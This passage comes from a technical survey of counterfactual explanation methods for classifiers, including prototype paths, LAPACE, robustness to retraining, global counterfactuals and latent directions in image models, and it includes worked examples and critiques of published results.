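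The table gives results on Californian housing data for ordinary networks, which learned only to classify, and for networks that also learned to generate data. Lower values are better throughout.

| | Ordinary, unfaithfulness | Ordinary, implausibility | Generative, unfaithfulness | Generative, implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
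| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

For the ordinary networks, REVISE halved the distance to real data but barely reduced the distance to what the networks had learned. ECCCo reduced the second distance but increased the first, which Altmeyer and colleagues take as a sign that these networks represented the class poorly. For the generative networks, REVISE improved on both measures and was about as faithful as ECCCo. A realistic counterfactual can therefore be faithful, but its realism is evidence about the classifier only if the classifier has learned what realistic inputs look like.

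This definition of faithfulness is questionable because an ordinary classifier only has to separate the classes, not learn what their members look like. Samples drawn from it may therefore be a poor guide to the inputs it will meet. The measure also barely distinguished the methods on handwritten digits, where a simple network gave 0.243 for ECCCo, 0.247 for the plain search and 0.248 for REVISE. Still, the objection is stronger against the prototype method without L_pred than against REVISE, whose search at least follows the classifier's gradient.

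### Heart recordings from real patients

Later work often uses a real case as the prototype instead of an average. In *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations*, Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues (2025) explain a network that sorts ten-second electrocardiograms into five classes: normal, infarction, changes in the ST segment or T wave, conduction disturbance and hypertrophy. Averaging such recordings would smooth away clinical detail, so they grouped the recordings in each class by shape and chose the most central recording of each group, which gave 27 prototypes in all.

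To explain a decision, the program takes the most similar prototype of the desired class and stretches or compresses its heartbeats to line up with the patient's. It then copies parts of the prototype into the patient's recording until the label changes, starting where the two differ most and giving extra weight to the tall spike in each heartbeat. As in the search without L_pred, the program uses the classifier to check the result, not to choose where to make the changes.

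| | Validity | Share of signal changed | Stability under small time shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prototype | 100% | 98% | 0.53 |
| Partial copy, no alignment | 100% | 80% | 0.51 |
| Partial copy with alignment | 81% | 78% | 0.76 |

Validity was perfect without alignment because the researchers kept only prototypes that the network classified correctly. Copying enough of such a prototype must eventually change the label. With alignment, validity ranged from 98.9% for infarction to 13.2% for hypertrophy.

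Mozolewski and colleagues attribute the failure on hypertrophy to a shortage of examples, since they had only 23 recordings and three prototypes. But the same three prototypes always worked before alignment, so the warping must have damaged something the network relied on. A shortage could contribute indirectly, because with only three prototypes, the program will often have to warp one a long way.

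Changing 78% of a recording is also a lot for a method that aims at sparse explanations, and most of what a doctor sees in the altered signal comes from another patient. Three clinicians who reviewed the results preferred to see one counterfactual at a time, with the important regions highlighted. They were concerned when a change from normal to infarction appeared in leads that didn't fit the known locations of infarcts. The mismatch could come from a fault in the network or from the copying, and the picture doesn't show which.

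### Measuring how hard one class is to turn into another

A prototype can also be the starting point. In *Counterfactual Transition Graphs*, Zaidi, Bobek and colleagues (2026) start from typical members of each class and measure how easily a classifier's decision can be moved from one class to another. Their data come from a glove that recorded the finger joints of 34 healthy people during six hand movements, including opening a clothes peg, touching the thumb to each fingertip, and turning a large or small cube.

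Zaidi and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of the 15 pairs of movements. For each class they chose the three recordings closest to the class average in that classifier's internal representation, so the prototypes depended on the model more directly than those from a separate autoencoder. They then made 13,500 attempts to turn prototypes of one class into the other, using four methods. Two methods replaced segments of the movement with segments from real recordings of the target class. The other two, which they call gradient-based, altered the signal directly.

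The replacement methods succeeded in 19% and 30% of attempts, and the gradient-based methods in 84% and 83%. The difference was greatest for the classes that were hardest to connect, such as the clothes peg and the fingertip movement, where the replacement methods succeeded in at most 2% of attempts and the gradient-based methods in 80% and 53%. On these boundaries, the gradient-based methods succeeded mainly by moving away from the real data. Between the clothes peg and a clockwise turn of the large cube, one of them ended at a Mahalanobis distance of about 50 from the nearest target prototype, compared with about 6 for a replacement method. But the real segments that the replacement methods borrowed didn't guarantee a realistic movement. In one attempt to turn the fingertip movement into the clothes peg, a replacement method produced jumps that no finger joint could make, and the decision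 didn't change.

A single success rate for each pair would therefore depend heavily on the mix of methods. Zaidi and colleagues ran the replacement methods with nine different settings, so those methods account for nine in ten of the pooled attempts. The pooled rate mainly shows whether splicing in real movements can change the decision.

By that measure, high accuracy didn't make a boundary easy to cross. The classifier for the clothes peg and the fingertip movement was 98.5% accurate, but 8% of attempts succeeded. For the clothes peg and a clockwise turn of the small cube, accuracy was 90.4% and 42% succeeded. Movements that are easy to tell apart may also be far apart, so that a few borrowed segments aren't enough to cross the boundary. That wouldn't explain the result for the fingertip movement and the same turn of the small cube, which had the highest success rate, 56%, with an accuracy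 of 98.0%. Across all 15 pairs, the rank correlation between accuracy and success was −0.37 (p = 0.18), too weak to establish a general rule from one dataset.

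## Credit and income data: stopping at the boundary or going on to the prototype

The GdVAE lets users choose how far to go along the path to the prototype, but only because Haselhoff and colleagues built its classifier around the prototypes. *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) offers the same choice for any classifier that a program can query. Its method, LAPACE, draws a straight line in latent space from a refused loan application to a typical approved one and decodes a series of points along it. The applicant can stop at the first point that the classifier approves or go on to the typical case.

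### Several prototypes for each class

For LAPACE, Jiang and colleagues train a variational autoencoder on real records labelled with the classifier's decisions. For a lender, the autoencoder would therefore learn what approved applications look like, whether or not those applicants repaid. Each class has several Gaussians in latent space, five in the main experiments, and each Gaussian's mean is a prototype. The encoder estimates which Gaussian a record belongs to, then maps the record to a latent point. Besides the usual penalties, training penalises uneven use of the Gaussians so that none goes unused.

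Labelling the records with the classifier's decisions is meant to make the prototypes describe the classifier, but it may not always work. Jiang and colleagues labelled the classifier's own training records this way. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, can nearly memorise its training records, and its decisions on them then mostly repeat the original labels. This may have happened with their credit data. A new forest trained on the first forest's decisions predicted only 74% of the first forest's decisions on other records, about the same as the first forest's accuracy on real outcomes (73%). For a neural network's decisions, the figure was 92%. The prototypes for the credit forest may therefore mostly describe the data rather than the forest.

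### Three places to stop

Let z_x be the latent point of the application and z_c one of the approved prototypes. The points on the line between them are

z_τ = (1 − τ)z_x + τz_c,

with τ running from 0 to 1. This is the same mixture as on the GdVAE's prototype path, with τ in place of κ. LAPACE has no formula for where the line crosses the boundary, so the program decodes each point and asks the classifier for its label. Five prototypes give each applicant five paths.

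Jiang and colleagues compare three points on each path. "First" is the first decoded point with the desired label, "Last" is the decoded prototype, and "Middle" is decoded from the latent point halfway between those two. If the label first flips at τ = 0.6, Middle is at τ = 0.8.

In the two-coordinate example, the inputs (4, 1) and (0, 3) start 4.47 apart, each with a score of 6, and both move toward the prototype at (−2, −1). A negative score means the desired class. The table places the first class flip exactly on the boundary, although in practice it lies slightly beyond.

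| Stopping point | τ | Score | Distance moved from (4, 1) | Distance between the two altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0 | 3.79 | 1.79 |
| Middle | 0.8 | −2 | 5.06 | 0.89 |
| Last | 1 | −4 | 6.32 | 0 |

The first flip on this line is farther from (4, 1) than the nearest boundary point, which is only 2.68 away. An applicant who takes First for the smallest change that would have secured the loan may therefore overestimate what was needed. Jiang and colleagues' results fit this. In their tests, copying the nearest real record with the desired label gave some of the smallest changes, and First's were only comparable, even though no approved record can be closer than the nearest boundary point. However, they averaged over all the counterfactuals each method offered, so the closest of an applicant's five first flips may need a smaller change than the average suggests.

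### What happened along the path

The tests used data on home-equity credit, wine quality, income and criminal recidivism. For each dataset, Jiang and colleagues trained a random forest and a neural network, with accuracies between 73% and 82%. They generated counterfactuals for 100 records with the unfavourable label and repeated this with five different sets of records. To test whether the counterfactuals survived retraining, they trained 20 new classifiers on different selections of the data and counted how many counterfactuals still had the desired label.

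From First to Last, the counterfactuals moved further from the original records, became more realistic and survived retraining more often, with all of them surviving at Last. On the credit and wine data, the classifier's confidence in the desired class also rose consistently along the paths. With some classifiers, confidence can fall again as a change continues in the same direction. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a random forest that would approve a person if they worked more hours, but refuse them again if their hours increased further.

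Jiang and colleagues measured realism with the local outlier factor, which compares the density of the data around a point with the density around its neighbours. A value near 1 is ordinary, and a lower value means the point lies in a denser region than its neighbours. LAPACE had the best values on every dataset, better even than the nearest-neighbour method. That method's counterfactuals are real records, so the local outlier factor measures how typical a counterfactual is, which isn't quite the same as how realistic it is.

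This may also explain why the prototypes scored well here, even though the GdVAE's prototype path gave the less realistic faces. Those faces had a worse FID because they lacked variety, but the local outlier factor is computed for each record separately, so a method's score doesn't suffer if it gives everyone the same few records.

Several of the rival methods also start from real records. RobX, which moves a counterfactual toward a training record in a region where the classifier's decision is stable, required changes about as large as Last's but was less realistic, offered less varied options and ran more slowly. DRCE, which picks several different records near the input, required smaller changes than Last but was less realistic and less stable. Copying a neighbour's record would also show one customer's file to another, which LAPACE avoids by using synthetic records.

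LAPACE depends on how well its autoencoder has learned the data. The classifiers gave every decoded prototype the intended label, but Jiang and colleagues warn that users must check this after each training run. They also trained new classifiers on synthetic records from the autoencoder. On the credit and wine data, these were at most 3 percentage points less accurate than classifiers trained on real records. The gap was about 13 points on the income data, which have many categorical features, such as occupation.

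### The price of perfect stability

Two nearly identical applicants might expect nearly identical explanations. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) defines instability as the expected distance between an input's counterfactual and that of a slightly altered copy. Jiang and colleagues added small amounts of noise to each record ten times and compared the resulting counterfactuals, which never varied for Last.

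The result couldn't have varied, because at τ = 1 the formula no longer contains the applicant's latent point. If noise moves that point by e, the altered point moves by (1 − τ)e at a fixed τ, so at τ = 0.8 only a fifth of the noise remains. But the same factor multiplies every difference between applicants, so the formula removes facts about the applicant at the same rate as noise.

At Last, every refused applicant therefore receives the same five records, whether they narrowly missed approval or were nowhere near it. A program that ignored the application and printed five fixed approved records would be just as stable and would survive retraining just as well. Applicants can still make a personal list of how their own record differs from each prototype. But the list adds nothing about the classifier except that it approves those five records, and many of the differences may be unnecessary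 for approval.

An explanation can be unstable and still correct. Suppose that either a slightly higher income or a slightly smaller debt would have secured a loan, and that the two changes are almost equally large. A small difference between two applicants may decide which change is smaller, so one hears about income and the other about debt, though both explanations are true.

Constraints can restore some individual detail. LAPACE lets the user forbid or limit certain values, then adjusts the latent point in small gradient steps until the decoded record complies. Jiang and colleagues tested this on the credit and wine data with five randomly chosen constraints per record. LAPACE found a valid counterfactual that met all five constraints for every record. It also did so when the program simply overwrote the forbidden values, so the test doesn't show that the gradient steps help. Two versions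 of FACE, a method that favours routes through dense data, succeeded for 74% to 100% of the records, depending on the dataset and classifier.

### From a 5 to a 7

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the paths with a handwritten 5 that turns into a 7. This autoencoder had three prototypes per digit, and the three 7s differed in style. One had a dash through the stem, which a single average 7 might have blurred. Jiang and colleagues then removed the dash by penalising dark pixels in that part of the image.

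The paper describes the paths as plausible evolutions from 5 to 7, but the pictures may pass through other digits. Software that transcribes the published images labels two of the paths as 5, then 9, then 7, and the third as 5, then 3, then 7. The 9s and 3s each last for three of the 21 steps, somewhere between τ = 0.65 and τ = 0.8. This is weak evidence, because half-formed digits are ambiguous and another reader might label them differently. A classifier can't settle the matter either, because the autoencoder in this example learned from the true labels, so the pictures show how it represents handwriting rather than any classifier's decisions.

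A detour through another digit would be unsurprising, since a straight line in latent space can cross that digit's region. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* makes the related objection that a path can look unnatural if it ignores how the decoder bends the space. A loan is either granted or refused, so there is no third class to pass through, but a path could still cross a region of unrealistic applications. That didn't happen on the credit and wine data, where the local outlier factor stayed near 1 along the whole path.

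### Why counterfactuals near the boundary lapse

Retraining a classifier moves its boundary. In the two-coordinate example, suppose retraining raises every input's score by 0.5. The first flip, which scored 0, now scores 0.5 and returns to its original class. Middle rises from −2 to −1.5 and stays in the target class, as does the prototype. If the boundary is equally likely to move either way, a counterfactual exactly on it has about an even chance of staying in the target class.

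Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, found almost exactly that on credit data. They generated counterfactuals for neural networks and tested them on 200 changed versions of each network. Some versions had new starting weights, different training data or another architecture; others had only small random changes to their weights. Fifty-two percent of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' search remained valid. The table gives distance as the average change per feature, in units of that feature's typical spread.

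| | Credit, survived | Credit, distance | Wine, survived | Wine, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 52% | 0.44 | 60% | 0.31 |
| APΔS | 95% | 0.36 | 96% | 0.24 |
| Nearest real record | 83% | 0.86 | 82% | 0.72 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 100% | 0.96 | 99.9% | 0.80 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100% | 1.37 | 100% | 1.30 |

Counterfactuals farther from the original usually held up better, but distance itself does not protect them. The nearest real record was about twice as far away as the counterfactual found by Wachter and colleagues' search, yet it still failed in about one case in six. APΔS made the smallest changes, and its counterfactuals remained valid about 95% of the time. It repeatedly makes small random changes to the network's weights and accepts a counterfactual only if it remains valid under nearly all of them, which gives it a margin beyond the boundary.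 An applicant may therefore be reasonably safe without getting close to the prototype.

But APΔS was less reliable elsewhere. On breast cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals survived small changes to the weights, but only 11% survived retraining from new starting weights. Kostrzewa and Zięba had based the size of these changes on a few small updates to each network, and on the cancer data those updates barely moved the weights. A survival rate therefore applies only to the kinds of change tested. Jiang and colleagues' perfect score for the prototypes comes from retraining on different selections of the same data, so a lender that changed its lending policy could still refuse a prototype.

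Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, prove that when the new model is chosen at random from all acceptable models, meaning those of nearly equal accuracy, the safest points are those the data most strongly favour approving. Suppose the data favour approving application A more strongly than application B. Swapping the two decisions in any acceptable model that approves B and refuses A gives a model that fits the data better, so it is also acceptable. The reverse swap worsens the fit and may produce an unacceptable model. More of the acceptable models therefore approve A than B.

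The proof assumes that a model can change its decision on one application without affecting any other, which real networks can't generally do. But in experiments on 39 datasets, Ganesh and colleagues found that advice that more often survived retraining tended to lie where most labels were favourable.

This safety has drawbacks for applicants. Ganesh and colleagues argue that such regions mostly reflect the behaviour of the majority. In most of their tests, advice that survived better also came with a larger gap between social groups in the burden of refusals and the changes needed to reverse them. They didn't test LAPACE, but its prototypes are typical approved cases by design, so the same concern applies. Having five prototypes may help if one represents a less common route to approval.

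Requiring advice to work for every plausible model can also be too strict. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) limits how much an applicant can change and looks for advice that works for a set of similarly accurate models. Adding more diverse models to the set could sharply reduce the success rate. Sometimes no change within the limit works for all of them, and the regions where different models predict approval may not overlap.

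Ganesh and colleagues propose that the lender instead take on some of the burden by training several equally good models and deploying one under which its earlier advice still holds. If each model has a probability p of approving an applicant who followed the advice, at least one of k independently trained models will do so with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 99.9% for p = 0.5 and k = 10. The lender has to deploy one model for everybody, so it can't always satisfy every applicant. In the experiments, choosing the best of ten models still kept more advice valid, especially where a moderate share would have stayed valid anyway.

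### What a lapsed explanation is still good for

Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, describe an applicant who follows the advice but is refused because the model has since been retrained. They suggest that organisations keep the explanations they have issued and use them to prevent such cases. Wachter and colleagues had proposed a contract in which the lender promises to grant the loan if the applicant meets the stated terms within a fixed period. The applicant could then safely follow even a counterfactual right at the boundary.

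Without such a promise, "your loan would have been granted at an income of £45,000" describes a decision the old model has already made. If it was true of that model, retraining doesn't make it false. Jiang and colleagues argue that counterfactuals that retraining easily invalidates probably reflect arbitrary behaviour of the model, not meaningful features. Even if they are right, that behaviour decided the applicant's case, and the applicant has good reason to ask for a review if another training run would have reversed the refusal.

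Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recommending how to get a better decision next time from contesting a past decision, which requires evidence that the decision may have been wrong. A lapsed counterfactual has failed as a recommendation, but it may still be such evidence. For example, a job applicant who would have got an interview had they been white has grounds to contest the rejection, even if the employer has since replaced the model.

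The two uses also tend to call for different counterfactuals. A recommendation has to change features that the applicant can change, whereas evidence of discrimination usually concerns features they can't, such as race or age. That evidence is clearer when only one of these features changes at a time. A prototype changes many features together, so it can't show that race alone made the difference, even if it stays valid each time the model is retrained.

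## One change applied to a whole class

LAPACE can give every refused applicant the same approved records to aim for. Other methods give them all the same change, such as "earn £8,000 more and borrow £1,000 less". This mainly helps someone checking a model before it is used. A lender that wants to know whether women find it harder than men to reverse a refusal would learn little from thousands of separate explanations. An explanation for one applicant can also hide a bias, as Wachter and colleagues warned. This is one reason Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, look for explanations of whole groups.

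### One shift for every applicant

In the simplest form of a shared change, the program finds one vector d and adds it to every input:

x′ = x + d.

Suppose a bank approves an application if the income is at least twice the loan, and it has refused five people. The same change is applied to all five applications: £8,000 more income and a loan £1,000 smaller. The smaller loan lowers the required income by £2,000, so the change makes up for an income shortfall of up to £10,000.

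| Applicant | Income | Loan | Missing income | After the shared change | Multiple of the change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £26,000 | £15,000 | £4,000 | approved | 0.4 |
| B | £34,000 | £20,000 | £6,000 | approved | 0.6 |
| C | £22,000 | £15,000 | £8,000 | approved | 0.8 |
| D | £51,000 | £30,000 | £9,000 | approved | 0.9 |
| E | £30,000 | £25,000 | £20,000 | refused | 2.0 |

The change works for four of the five, so its validity is 80%. E is still refused after earning more and borrowing less. Doubling the change would help E, but A would then make a change five times as large as necessary. Ley and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between coverage, the share of inputs that the change flips, and average cost. With a rigid shift, full coverage requires everyone to make a change large enough for the input furthest from the boundary.

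Their method keeps the direction the same but lets each input move a different distance:

x′ = x + kd.

If each applicant gets the multiple in the last column, the bank approves all five, and the average multiple is 0.94 instead of 2.

When the boundary is flat, one shared direction gives every applicant the smallest possible change, because the shortest routes to the boundary are all parallel, as the formulas for the GdVAE showed. If a pound of income counts the same as a pound of loan, the smallest change for every applicant cuts the loan by £2 for each extra £1 of income. A would need £800 more income and a loan £1,600 smaller, and E would need changes five times as large. So the nearest-boundary path, which Haselhoff and colleagues call local, has the form that Ley and colleagues call global.

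Suppose another bank's decision boundary has a corner because the bank requires both an income of at least £30,000 and a loan of at most £10,000. One applicant earns £25,000 and wants £8,000, so she needs only £5,000 more income. Another earns £35,000 and wants £14,000, so he needs only a loan £4,000 smaller. The smallest single change that works for both is £5,000 more income and a loan £4,000 smaller, which is more than either of them needs. *GLANCE* (Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar case to show that the best shared change may not be the best change for any individual. A program that only picks from a list of individual explanations can therefore miss the best shared change.

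Ley and colleagues' results on the HELOC data, which describe applications for home-equity credit, fit this pattern. One direction reversed every refusal by a logistic regression, whose boundary is flat, with an average change of 0.5. On this scale, moving a number by a tenth of its range counts as 1, and so does changing a category. For a neural network, one direction reversed 93% of refusals with a change of 4.3, and for a set of boosted decision trees, 58% with a change of 2.4. But on German credit data, one direction reversed 95% of refusals by the trees and only 82% of those by the logistic regression, so the flatness of the boundary isn't the only thing that matters. Many features in the German data are categories, and Ley and colleagues also capped the size of the change.

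### Categories and rules

GLOBE-CE can apply a shift to a category because programs usually store a category as a list of numbers, with a 1 in the position of the applicant's category and 0 everywhere else. It adds the shift to this list and takes the position with the largest number as the new category.

Suppose there are three types of bank account and the shift is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.7) multiplied by k. An applicant with the first type starts at (1, 0, 0) and switches to the third type once k exceeds 1.11. An applicant with the second type also switches to the third, but only once k exceeds 1.67. Ley and colleagues prove that, for any shift, everyone whose category changes within a feature ends up in the same category, and a larger k only adds to the categories that people leave. A shift is therefore equivalent to a list of if-then rules with one destination per feature. In their German credit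 example, moving everyone to one particular account status reversed 81% of the refusals. Further rules about telephones and employment raised this to 94%.

An earlier method, AReS, searches for rules directly. In *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020) build each rule from a group, a condition and a change, for example "if the applicant is a man, and his salary is below $50,000, then raise it above $50,000". AReS looks for a short list of rules that covers many people, rarely fails to reverse the decision and requires only small changes. The list doesn't help people who fit no rule, or people who fit a rule but whose decision isn't reversed by its change, and Rawal and Lakkaraju count these two groups separately.

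AReS's rules need ranges, so it has to divide numbers such as income into bins. *Global Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports that too few bins make the recommended changes unrealistic, while too many make the search take too long. In tests by Ley and colleagues, this difficulty showed on HELOC, where the features are numbers. AReS reversed only 2% to 5% of refusals there, compared with between 61% and 85% on the German credit data, depending on the classifier.

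Ley and colleagues also tested whether people could detect bias from GLOBE-CE and AReS explanations. After excluding participants who had misunderstood the basic concepts, they had eight machine learning practitioners for each method. The first model was biased against women, yet most of the women it rejected needed a change with a cost of 1, while most of the rejected men needed one with a cost of 2. In each group, seven of the eight people said that reversing a decision was harder for one sex. Seven people described the bias correctly with GLOBE-CE, and none did with AReS. For a second model, four described it correctly with GLOBE-CE, and again none did with AReS.

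The groups were tiny, and the shared direction may not explain GLOBE-CE's better results. For the first model, GLOBE-CE also showed how many people each rule applied to, which a reader needs to know to work out who faces the higher cost. AReS rules might have done as well with the same numbers beside them.

### From one group to many

Applicant E could also be given a separate change. GLANCE automates this. It first sorts the refused applicants into many small clusters and finds several changes that would work for the centre of each. It then merges clusters step by step until only the permitted number remains. For each remaining cluster, it keeps the change that reverses the most refusals. Two clusters can merge because their members are alike or because similar changes work for them. For example, a young renter and an older homeowner could end up in the same cluster because both need a smaller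 loan.

In one version of GLANCE, people can use whichever of the final changes is easiest for them. In another, a decision tree sorts people into groups and everyone in a group gets the same change, which is less flexible but simpler to use as a policy.

Kavouras and colleagues allowed each method four changes. For a neural network that predicted income from census data, GLANCE flipped every unfavourable prediction at an average cost of 4.6. A faster version of AReS flipped 12% at an average cost of 1.0. The second average is lower only because it leaves out everyone for whom the changes failed, and people near the boundary are the easiest to help. Similarly, 40% of the shared change in the bank example would have a very low cost but help only A.

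In *Unifying Perspectives*, Furman and colleagues put single inputs, groups and whole classes into one formula:

X′ = X + KSD.

Each row of X is an input, and each row of D is a possible change. S assigns every input to one row of D, and K sets how far each input moves. If D has one row, the formula gives the rigid shift when every input moves the same distance and the GLOBE-CE form when the distances vary. If D has a row for every input, it gives individual explanations. The program searches for the changes, the distances and the groups at the same time. It penalises both the use of many groups and any altered inputs that fall where the data are sparse.

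Dividing the class into groups should never make the best available answer worse, but a search may not find that answer. For a neural network on HELOC, the version with one change for the whole class moved applicants an average distance of 0.36. The version with groups used an average of 17 groups, moved applicants further (0.48) and produced less realistic applications. Both versions reversed every refusal. Either the search ended too early or the extra penalties for the groups led it away from a better solution.

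For handwritten digits, a change shared by the whole class moved the images about eight times as far as Wachter and colleagues' method did when it searched for a separate change for each image. Grouping the images helped make the changes readable. The program sorted a set of 9s into three groups, and within each group it turned the 9s into 0s by adding and removing ink in the same places.

### How the methods compare in the CEL benchmark

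Comparisons between these methods are unreliable because each research team chooses its own data and settings. The faster version of AReS reversed 99.8% of a neural network's unfavourable predictions about credit card default in tests by Ley and colleagues, but 19% in tests by Kavouras and colleagues, who allowed only four changes. To make comparisons fairer, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues ran 14 methods on 18 datasets with the same classifiers and measurements in *CEL* (2026).

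AReS had a validity of only 0.17 on the census income data. GLOBE-CE and a one-group version of GLANCE had perfect or nearly perfect validity, and GLANCE with several groups matched the methods that explain one input at a time. AReS produces separate rules for separate groups, so the CEL paper describes it poorly when it attributes the failure to a search for a single fixed change for the whole population. The bins and the people whom no rule fits seem more likely causes.

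GLANCE doesn't always achieve high validity either. In the earlier tests in *Unifying Perspectives*, one-group GLANCE flipped 97% of the decisions on HELOC, but only 57% on wines and 30% on digits. GLOBE-CE flipped none of the digit decisions.

Validity also doesn't measure where the altered inputs end up. Gemou and colleagues call a flip "supported" if it ends near real members of the new class and "unsupported" if it doesn't, but a validity rate counts both as successes. In the CEL benchmark, individual explanations stayed closer to the data than GLANCE's did, even when both methods always changed the decision. Furman and colleagues explain that a change chosen to suit the centre of a group inevitably pushes members at its edge into sparser regions.

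If two classes have the same shape and spread, a shift that moves the centre of one onto the centre of the other also moves its edge onto the other's edge. If the new class is more compact or has a different shape, inputs near the edge of the old class can land outside the new one. For example, if the new class has half the spread, an input two standard deviations from the old centre lands four standard deviations from the new one.

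### One direction for many photographs

Adding the same ink to every 9 can work because the digits are centred and drawn on a small grid. In photographs, mouths are in different places, so a shared change to the pixels would put a smile in the wrong place on some faces. Sobieski and Biecek (2024) therefore look for a shared change in latent space in *Global Counterfactual Directions*.

Sobieski and Biecek use a diffusion autoencoder, which describes an image with two codes. The first, typically a list of 512 numbers, holds most of what the picture shows, such as the face and its expression. The second is as large as the image and holds details such as the arrangement of individual hairs. A decoder rebuilds the image from both codes by gradually removing noise. Sobieski and Biecek alter only the first code, z.

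The method starts from a single photograph and makes thousands of random small changes to its short code. The decoder turns each altered code into an image. For each image, the method records the classifier's score and a standard measure of how different the image looks from the original. It then trains a small network to predict both numbers directly from the code. The classifier may be a closed system that returns only scores, but the small network's slopes can be calculated because its weights are known. About 8,000 altered images were enough, and 1,000 gave nearly as good a result.

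The gradient of the small network at the original photograph gives the direction in which the sum of the score and the visual difference increases fastest. Sobieski and Biecek use the opposite direction as their main one. They take further directions from the eigenvectors of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. These eigenvectors are at right angles to one another, so they tend to alter different things in the picture.

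To explain a new photograph, the program encodes it and tries 128 step sizes along the same direction. Each step again has the form x′ = x + kd, but in latent space. The program keeps the image that best balances a changed score against a small visual difference. The table shows how often one direction, found from one image, changed the classifier's decision on other images. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays.

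| Images and decision | Gradient direction | Best Hessian direction |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smile | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| CelebA, age | 96.0% | 91.2% |
| CelebA-HQ, smile | 97.5% | 91.4% |
| CelebA-HQ, age | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| CheXpert, fluid around the lung | 91.1% | 86.3% |
| CheXpert, lung opacity | 91.4% | 81.2% |
| CheXpert, medical devices | 89.4% | 78.7% |
| CheXpert, lung lesion | 74.7% | 55.2% |
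| CheXpert, collapsed lung tissue | 78.3% | 99.2% |

On CelebA-HQ, the direction for age gave more realistic images than TiME, an earlier method that also needs only the classifier's outputs (FID 9.5 against 20.9). The direction also changed the decision more often, in 96% of cases against 90%. But it altered an average of 4.5 facial attributes per image, while ACE, which can use the classifier's gradients, altered as few as 1.5.

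### Why one photograph can be enough

If the score were exactly linear in latent space, f(z) = w·z + b, its gradient would be w everywhere, so the direction computed from one photograph would apply to all of them. The high flip rates suggest that the score is somewhat close to linear in the latent space of a good autoencoder, even though the classifier is a deep network with a curved boundary in pixel space.

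Sobieski and Biecek conclude that the latent space encodes how the classifier decides in the form of global directions. The flip rates alone are not enough to establish this, because a shared direction that differs from w can still flip every decision if it lowers the score and the steps are long enough. In the two-coordinate example, w is (1, 2), and the shortest route from (4, 1) to the boundary is 2.68 units long. A route that changes only the first coordinate also reaches the boundary, after 6 units. The experiment's limit on step size rules out directions that barely affect the score, but it leaves many others.

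Their own check supports this reading. They repeated the search for the age direction from five different photographs. The flip rates barely varied (mean 96.4%, standard deviation 0.8 points), but the directions changed the faces in visibly different ways, for example around the eyes and chin. If the score were linear and the small network's estimate were perfect, the classifier would have contributed the same gradient each time, so either the score is curved or the estimate is noisy. In both cases a direction, like a prototype path, can include changes that weren't needed to flip the decision. Features that change in the same way from every starting photograph are better evidence of what the classifier uses.

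How many decisions a direction flips also depends on the autoencoder. When Sobieski and Biecek used StyleGAN-XL, another image generator, the age direction flipped 76% of decisions instead of 96%. They attribute the drop mainly to StyleGAN-XL's weaker ability to generate and rebuild images. A direction can therefore be much less global in one latent space than in another, even when the decisions to be explained are the same.

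A further test raises doubts about what the flips mean. Sobieski and Biecek took an autoencoder trained only on celebrity portraits and applied it to photographs of objects. One direction changed the decision from "banjo" to "acoustic guitar" for 88% of the images, and from "cowboy hat" to "sombrero" for 90%. They take this as evidence that the method works even on unfamiliar data. But the autoencoder had little chance to learn how a banjo differs from a guitar, so the decisions may have changed because of textures or colours that nobody would accept as an explanation.

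Sobieski and Biecek also produce heat maps meant to show which changes in the image mattered to the score. They move the image along the direction in small steps. For each pixel, they divide the change in the score at each step by the change in that pixel, average the results and multiply by the pixel's total change. In their example, the map highlights the teeth and the tip of the nose but not the hair clip, which had also changed.

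The calculation can't reliably make this distinction, because all the pixels change at once. Suppose the score falls by 5 over five steps, while one pixel brightens by 10 levels per step and another by 1. The first pixel's ratios are ten times smaller, but its total change is ten times larger, so both pixels get the same value. Any pixel that changes at a steady rate gets that value, whether or not the classifier responds to it. Differences in the map come from pixels that change unevenly or not at all.

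In later work, *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the search over step sizes with a formula. It first approximates the classifier with a linear one in latent space. For a chosen direction v, the altered code is

z′ = z − 2(w·z)/(w·v) v,

which reverses the sign of the linear score. The step is different for every image, but the direction is the same. If v hardly affects the score, w·v is close to zero and the step becomes enormous, so the formula also gives a warning about directions that the classifier mostly ignores.

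Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, build a global explanation from individual images. They make a separate counterfactual for each image, measure how much described features changed, and combine these measurements across images, so no single direction has to work for every image. However, an average can hide opposite changes. If half the faces lose a beard and the other half gain one, the average change is zero.

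### Reasons that hold for every input

A direction that flips 97% of a dataset fails for some inputs. Amgoud and Cooper are stricter and require a global reason to hold for every possible input of a class. They consider classifiers whose features each have a limited number of values, like the one that picks an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity.

A reason can be necessary or sufficient. A necessary reason is something present whose absence would change the decision. Heat is a global necessary reason for the beach, because the classifier never picks the beach without it. A sufficient reason is something whose presence would produce a different decision. Mild weather is a global sufficient reason against the beach, because the classifier never picks the beach on a mild day.

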